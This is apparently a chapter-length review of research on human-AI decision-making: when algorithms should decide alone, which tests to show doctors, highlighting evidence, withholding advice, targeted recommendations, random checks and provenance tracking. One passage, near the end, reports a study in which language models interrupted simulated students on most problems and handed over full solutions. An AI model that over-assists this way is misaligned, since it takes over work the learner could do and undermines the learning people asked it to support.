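If the algorithm is far better than the user, correcting the user's beliefs may not be worth the effort. Suppose an algorithm is right about 98% of cases and a doctor about 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, they disagree about 30.8% of patients, and the doctor is right in only one in 22 of those disagreements. The doctor could improve on the algorithm only by overruling it in cases where the doctor was more likely to be right, and those cases may be almost impossible to identify. Even if the doctor always chose correctly between the two answers, accuracy would rise by only 1.4 percentage points.

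In the identity, v(H | A) is now tiny, so almost any penalty exceeds it. Teaching the doctor would reduce the penalty, but even with no penalty, the pair would do only slightly better than the algorithm alone. Teaching also has a downside if it requires giving some patients worse diagnoses along the way.

The working paper on radiologists similarly concludes that, unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes in using the AI, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a fact-checking task and found that the best policy lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the prediction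 added a negligible amount. People gave confident AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information rather than because they underrated the AI.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a person should always have the final say. It fits the meta-analyses, since combinations of people and AI lost the most where the AI was better than the person, and *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The argument is weaker where people have information that never reaches the algorithm, such as the shop manager's knowledge of the festival, or where advice can bring out what they know, as conversation seems to have done for Riedl and Weidmann's participants. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) try to design advice that preserves people's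 correct answers and helps where they would have been wrong.

Automation also requires someone to know in which cases the algorithm is better. The outcomes needed to tell may be missing for the same reason that the user's belief is wrong. In the lending example, an algorithm trained on the lender's own files might predict with high confidence that seasonal workers are bad risks. If the lender let the algorithm decide the cases where it was confident, the algorithm would refuse them all, and no loan officer would see their applications and perhaps approve one.

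## What lets a wrong belief be corrected?

The lender in that example could correct its belief by lending to some seasonal workers and seeing who repays, because it lacks only outcomes. Other users learn the outcome of every case and still stay wrong, some because they never see the feature they misjudge and others because they get a verdict without the facts behind it. A remedy has to supply what the user lacks, whether experience, reasons or outcomes, and someone has to spend money or effort to provide it.

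### Experience with the features a user misjudges

In Noti and colleagues' model, where features are independent, a wrong belief about a test does no harm as long as the test's result stays hidden. Guan and colleagues study correlated features, and there the belief can do harm even when the result is hidden, because the doctor guesses each missing result and gives the guess the same weight as a real one.

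Suppose a hospital can run only one of two tests on each patient. The results have a correlation of 0.5, so if one is a standard deviation above average, the best guess for the other is half a standard deviation above. The doctor knows that test 1 has a true weight of 1, but gives test 2 a weight of −1 when its true weight is 0.

When the algorithm shows test 1, the doctor guesses the result of test 2 and subtracts that guess from the prediction. This causes a squared error of 0.25 for every patient. Showing test 2 instead would cause an error of 1.75 for one patient. If the doctor learns test 2's true weight from that patient, the algorithm can then show test 1 for every later patient with no error.

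Always showing test 1 and showing test 2 once lead to the same total error after seven patients. After 1,000 patients, the totals are 250 and 1.75. Always showing test 2 is even worse, adding 0.75 per patient after the first. Guan and colleagues prove that whenever any two features are correlated, there are cases in which every fixed choice of tests is worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor, provided that the algorithm's patience is close enough to 1. A weaker correlation only slows the buildup of error. With a correlation of 0.1, always showing test 1 would add 0.01 per patient, and its total error would take 199 patients to match that of showing test 2 once.

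Guan and colleagues assume that a doctor learns about a test only by seeing its results. A real doctor who tracked their errors would notice that their predictions were half as large as they should be, and might then raise the weight of test 1 to 1.5. Their predictions would then be right, since 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, but they would now be wrong about both tests. No later patient's outcome would reveal these errors until the algorithm showed test 2.

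### How strong the correlation has to be

Guan and colleagues work out exactly when a fixed choice stops being best in a symmetrical case. Both tests have the same true weight a, the doctor starts by giving each a weight of 0, and each use of a test divides the doctor's error about it by α. A higher α means faster learning. If e₁ and e₂ are the remaining errors in the doctor's weights and ρ is the correlation, the average squared error when the doctor sees test 1 is

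(1 − ρ²) × a² + (e₁ + ρ × e₂)²

apart from random noise. The first term is the part of test 2 that nobody could guess from test 1. It is the same whichever test the doctor sees, so it drops out of the comparison.

Now suppose the doctor has used test 1 so often that e₁ is practically 0, but has never used test 2, so that its error is still e. Showing test 1 forever costs ρ²e² per patient. With patience δ, that adds up to

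ρ²e² ÷ (1 − δ)

Showing test 2 once costs e² for that patient. It also divides the doctor's error about test 2 by α, so returning to test 1 afterwards costs only ρ²e² ÷ α² per patient. The total is

e² + δ × ρ²e² ÷ [α² × (1 − δ)]

Setting the two totals equal and solving for ρ gives the threshold:

ρ\* = √[(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ/α²)]

If the correlation is above ρ\*, the algorithm should show test 2. Guan and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies at every stage, however often the doctor has used each test.

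| Patience δ | Threshold if each use halves the error (α = 2) | Threshold if each use removes about 5% of it (α = 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

When an algorithm is expected to handle about 100 patients and the learner is fairly fast, even a weak correlation is enough reason to vary the tests. If it is expected to handle only two patients, varying the tests is justified only when they are nearly interchangeable.

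### Why the best policy explores and then commits

Above the threshold, the best policy in this symmetrical case is to alternate between the tests forever, because they are equally useful once the doctor can read both. Usually, though, one set of tests is better than the rest. Guan and colleagues prove that the best policy is then for the algorithm to vary the tests for a while and afterwards show a single set permanently.

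With independent features, practice with one set of tests never made another set more useful, so there was no reason to start with one and switch. Correlated features give a reason, because practice with test 2 also improves the doctor's guesses when they see only test 1. But each further use of test 2 teaches the doctor less. The exploration ends once the gain from another lesson is smaller than the harm to the current patient from not using the best set.

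Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of tests grows. Guan and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for scheduling tests would also solve vertex cover, a classic hard problem of picking a few points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. In their proof, the points represent tests and the links represent correlations between them. Choosing five of 25 tests gives 53,130 possible sets for each patient, and what the doctor learns from one set changes the value of all the others.

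Small problems are manageable because the algorithm only has to track how many times the doctor has seen each test, not in what order. In simulations with two tests, planning 120 patients ahead and then repeating the last choice achieved at least 99% of the best possible performance.

In one simulated setting, the best fixed choice achieved 93% of the best possible performance at a correlation of 0.5 but only 53% at 0.99, where its error was nearly twice the minimum. Exploration was unnecessary for one simulated doctor at correlations up to 0.5, but it lasted for 49 patients at 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. When the doctor could see two of three tests for each patient, exploration averaged fewer than 24 patients at every correlation tried.

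The doctors are simulated and learn exactly as the model assumes, and the policy has not been tested in a hospital. The model limits the number of tests but treats them all as equally expensive and safe. In practice, the patient who gets the exploratory test bears its risk and gets a worse diagnosis, while later patients benefit. If old records contain both test results and the final diagnosis, doctors could practise on those instead.

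Exploration also leaves some wrong beliefs uncorrected. There is no reason for the algorithm to teach the doctor about a test that is uncorrelated with the ones it will eventually show, or about one that the doctor misjudges only slightly. And a doctor who never learns the diagnosis can see every test many times without learning how informative any of them is.

### Reasons the user can check

More experience doesn't help a user who receives only verdicts, such as the doctor who agreed with every recommendation while misjudging both tests. That doctor needs to see the evidence behind the verdicts. Guo and Spiess study an algorithm that reads the whole file and highlights a few entries for the user, who then decides. The entries are genuine and the user can verify them, which isn't always true of a written summary.

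The choice of which entries to show can also carry information, and a clever design can go wrong here. Suppose loan applicants have either 0 or 1 past defaults and either 0 or 9 years in their job, with all four combinations equally common. The algorithm can show only one of the two numbers. It shows the defaults if their sum is odd and the years if it is even.

An officer who knows this rule can always work out the missing number. If they see "1 default", the sum must be odd, so the applicant has spent 0 years in the job. A naive officer, who takes the entry at face value, guesses 4.5 years and is always off by 4.5. Averaged over all applicants, the naive officer's squared error is 10.25. The error would have been 0.25 if the algorithm had shown the years every time. Widening the gap beyond 9 years would increase the naive officer's error without limit.

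Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, who ignore the rule the algorithm uses to select what to highlight. Readers who correctly understand the rule never do worse on average than naive readers, so a policy that works for naive readers is safe for both. It is also easier to compute, because finding the best policy for readers who understand the rule is NP-hard even if the algorithm can highlight only one entry.

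Highlighting the most surprising entries is a simple rule that works well when entries are unrelated. Suppose a file has many yes-or-no entries, each "yes" in 10% of cases, and only a tenth of them can be shown. Showing the same entries every time leaves an average squared error of 0.081 per entry. Showing the entries that are "yes" reduces this to about 0.009 for a naive reader, who still assigns every hidden entry a 10% chance of being "yes". Telling readers the rule would reduce the error almost to zero, since they could conclude that the hidden entries are "no".

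The accuracy of such conclusions depends on how accurately the reader understands the cases. When Guo and Spiess tried their method on real housing data, simulated readers who drew conclusions from the selection did slightly worse than naive ones. With one highlighted entry, their loss was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the naive readers. They reasoned correctly, but from a statistical model that only approximated the real homes.

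Highlighting takes the user's time and may leave something important hidden, and the person described in the file bears that risk. Guo and Spiess tested it only in simulations. But in an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people predicted demand more accurately after seeing which features an algorithm used, which suggests that this kind of information can help.

Highlighting can't by itself correct a wrong belief about what an entry means. Guo and Spiess assume that users have accurate beliefs about how features go together, and leave mistaken beliefs for future work. An officer who wrongly thinks seasonal workers are risky would give "seasonal worker" the wrong weight whether or not the algorithm highlighted it. Highlighting might even make the error worse by drawing attention to the entry.

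### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

Designers can also try to keep bad advice from reaching the user. In *selective prediction*, the algorithm withholds predictions that could do harm and leaves those decisions to the user. Researchers have mostly evaluated this by simulation, assuming that when a prediction is withheld, people decide as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

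The clinicians read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They decided on a treatment for each condition. They worked on three cases alone, then six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each condition. For about half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic, and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions were marked for withholding.

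| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. They may also have focused on the conditions with a prediction. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more cases than they did alone, compared with 13 points for the others, but this comparison was exploratory and the groups also differed in age and training.

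The harm falls on patients who go untreated, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

Even perfect withholding of advice could at most prevent new wrong beliefs, not correct those the clinician already held. Noti and Chen's participants, for example, kept their own way of predicting because the advice came only when it was likely to help.

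### Advice aimed at people's mistakes

If people already get some cases right, an algorithm can concentrate on the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this idea with 1,083 people who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants saw the job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

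| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's own best decision for each type | 76.2% |
| Own best decision, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best decision for non-engineers only | 81.6% |
| Best decision for non-engineers, but silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

The algorithm that produced the best result differed from the one in the second row only in its advice on personality type E. Most type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them, and participants could recognise good engineers without help. The algorithm therefore ignored the engineers and recommended against type E. On its own, it was less accurate than the other algorithm. A manager who always followed it would have been right only 72% of the time and would have rejected good engineers of type E.

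Participants could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and never learned whether a decision was right. The experiment therefore shows that better-targeted advice improves decisions, but not that it changes beliefs.

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive a rule for real data, which they call learning from mistakes. The designer first collects decisions that people made without advice. For our lender, which needs at least 80% of borrowers to repay, the rule for each type of applicant would be roughly this:

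- Recommend approval if at least 80% of those whom officers refuse would have repaid.
- Recommend refusal if no more than 80% of those whom officers approve do repay.
- Otherwise, say nothing.

If both conditions hold, the algorithm makes whichever recommendation has the larger expected gain. Seasonal workers repay 90% of the time, so the algorithm would recommend approving them, which is the advice the officer needs.

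The rule is guaranteed to do no harm on average if its assumptions hold, but two of them are doubtful here. The first is that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would otherwise be right. This may hold for someone who is unsure, but an officer with an entrenched wrong belief is often both wrong and confident. The second is that people decide no worse when the algorithm gives no recommendation than they would without the algorithm, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more cases.

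McLaughlin and Spiess list a more basic problem among the practical difficulties: the designer has to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. If nobody lends to seasonal workers, the lender has no repayment records from which the algorithm could learn whether refusing them was a mistake.

### Help that adapts to the person

An algorithm can also vary the kind of help it gives. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system for a task in which people choose exercises for fictional patients. They gave 142 people randomly varied help, such as a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or advice only on request. They then used the data to train one policy to maximise correct decisions and another to maximise what people had learned by the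 end. The policies took into account how uncertain the AI was and how much a person enjoys effortful thinking (their "need for cognition").

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy clearly improved decisions. The policy trained for learning was much less successful. It taught people more than the accuracy policy did only in the smaller experiment, and only among those with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that learning provides a weaker training signal than accuracy, and that none of the available kinds of help reliably taught people the task. They also found that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for advice when it was available only on request.

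AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a 2026 press release on this line of research, presents adaptive help as a possible way to support people's skills as well as their accuracy. The experiments give good evidence for accuracy but little for skills. The accuracy policy produced better immediate decisions than the learning policy, so a hospital that chose the learning policy would be accepting worse decisions for its current patients in exchange for lessons that might not work.

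Current assistants may be poor teachers without special training. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four language models watched a simulated student work through 1,500 problems and could interrupt once to help. They interrupted 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the student's reasoning. Two of the four interrupted on nearly all the problems the student would have solved alone. On brain teasers, 50 human teachers waited longer than the models and gave hints, while the models tended to give the full solution.

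The models' help corrected 25.5% of the answers and spoiled 5.4%, but it didn't reliably help the simulated student with new problems of the same kind. This is weak evidence about what people would learn, and newer models may be more restrained. Still, help can easily correct a wrong answer without changing the belief behind it.

### Outcomes from cases nobody acted on

The lender can't learn from any of these methods whether the seasonal workers it refuses would have repaid. It can find out directly by lending to a random sample of them.

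The loan officer from the first example gives an 80% probability to a default rate of 40% and a 20% probability to the true rate of 10%. If the lender approved randomly chosen seasonal workers, it would take about ten loans on average before the officer's estimate fell below the 20% break-even point. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100. A break-even point of 20% then means that a default loses $400. The cost of the ten loans depends on who is right:

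| | Average result per loan | Ten loans |
|---|---|---|
| If 40% default | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| What the officer expects | −$70 | −$700 |
| If 10% default (the truth) | +$50 | +$500 |

The trial can make sense even to an officer who expects it to lose money. They see a 20% chance that it will reveal a profit of $50 on every later seasonal applicant, which is an expected gain of $10 per applicant. So by their own beliefs, the $700 is well spent if the lender expects more than about 70 further seasonal applicants. This calculation is approximate because ten loans don't always settle the question.

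The lender can usually afford such a trial, though borrowers who default suffer as well. Random checks are harder to justify elsewhere. Doing a biopsy on someone whom both doctor and algorithm consider healthy puts that patient at risk, and releasing a defendant at random may endanger the public. If the outcome exists but is hidden, as with a tumour, doctors can sometimes follow up a random sample of patients a year later instead, which is safer but slower.

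Random checks can also correct a user's opinion of the algorithm, but only if the user allows for how the cases were chosen. For example, the doctor who biopsies only the patients a good algorithm flags comes to distrust it because half of its alarms are false. If the doctor simply added the randomly checked patients to the tally of right and wrong predictions, someone would have to check about 40% of all the patients the algorithm cleared before the tally favoured it. A random sample of 5% of them is enough if the doctor counts each patient in that sample as 20.

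The feedback experiments described earlier support this remedy only indirectly, because Jones and colleagues' participants got feedback on every conversation, not on a random sample. Biswas and colleagues' participants often ignored feedback, so supplying outcomes doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Outcomes also can't correct someone whose model rules out the truth, like the instructor who believed in criticism.

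### A judgment on record before the advice

Users can learn more about their own judgment from outcomes if there is a record of what they thought before they saw the advice. A doctor who reads the algorithm's diagnosis first, without recording their own, can't tell later whether a success was their own. If both diagnoses are recorded, the doctor can see which was right when they differed, and the hospital can see whether the doctor's unaided judgment is getting better or worse. The record also provides the unassisted decisions required for McLaughlin and Spiess's rule, and training data that the current advice hasn't directly changed.

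Recording a judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice doesn't protect later judgments from the algorithm's influence. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, this procedure revealed the drift in people's first answers but didn't prevent it.

This remedy takes extra time on every case, and a hurried user may enter a careless first answer. It also can't expose an error that the user and the algorithm both make, such as refusing seasonal workers.

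### Tracking where evidence came from

People and AI systems may keep repeating each other's claims, as in Qiu and colleagues' model of mutual trust. A record of where each claim came from would let them count each observation only once, despite the repetition.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to use such records. Each model read a set of reports on a yes-or-no question, with links showing which reports contained a new observation and which only repeated an earlier one. The training rewarded the models for leaving their answer unchanged after a repeated report and for changing it by the same amount after a new observation, regardless of how many repetitions came before.

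The researchers compared these models with versions trained only on correct probabilities for individual sets of reports. After eight repetitions of old evidence, the comparison version of one model had shifted its odds by a factor of about 2.8, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. With the new training, the factor was about 1.1, which moves 50% to 52%. The models' errors in responding to new observations also fell by more than 40%, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore all evidence.

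Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which people repeated a model's claims more often when the model was more confident. The new training reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. Because the people's behavior was simulated with a formula, the experiment shows that models can learn to discount repetition but doesn't show whether users would.

The models also received the origin of every report. In practice, the people who handle the information would have to keep a record of a claim's origin whenever a person or a system quoted, summarised or copied it. Users might also have to reveal sources they would prefer to keep private.

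Even a perfect record of where a belief came from would not correct a wrong observation. Suppose a loan officer's small sample of files happens to show a default rate of 14% when the true rate is 10%. With such a record, the officer would still estimate 14%, but would count the sample only once, however often the AI repeated the figure. A larger sample could then outweigh it.
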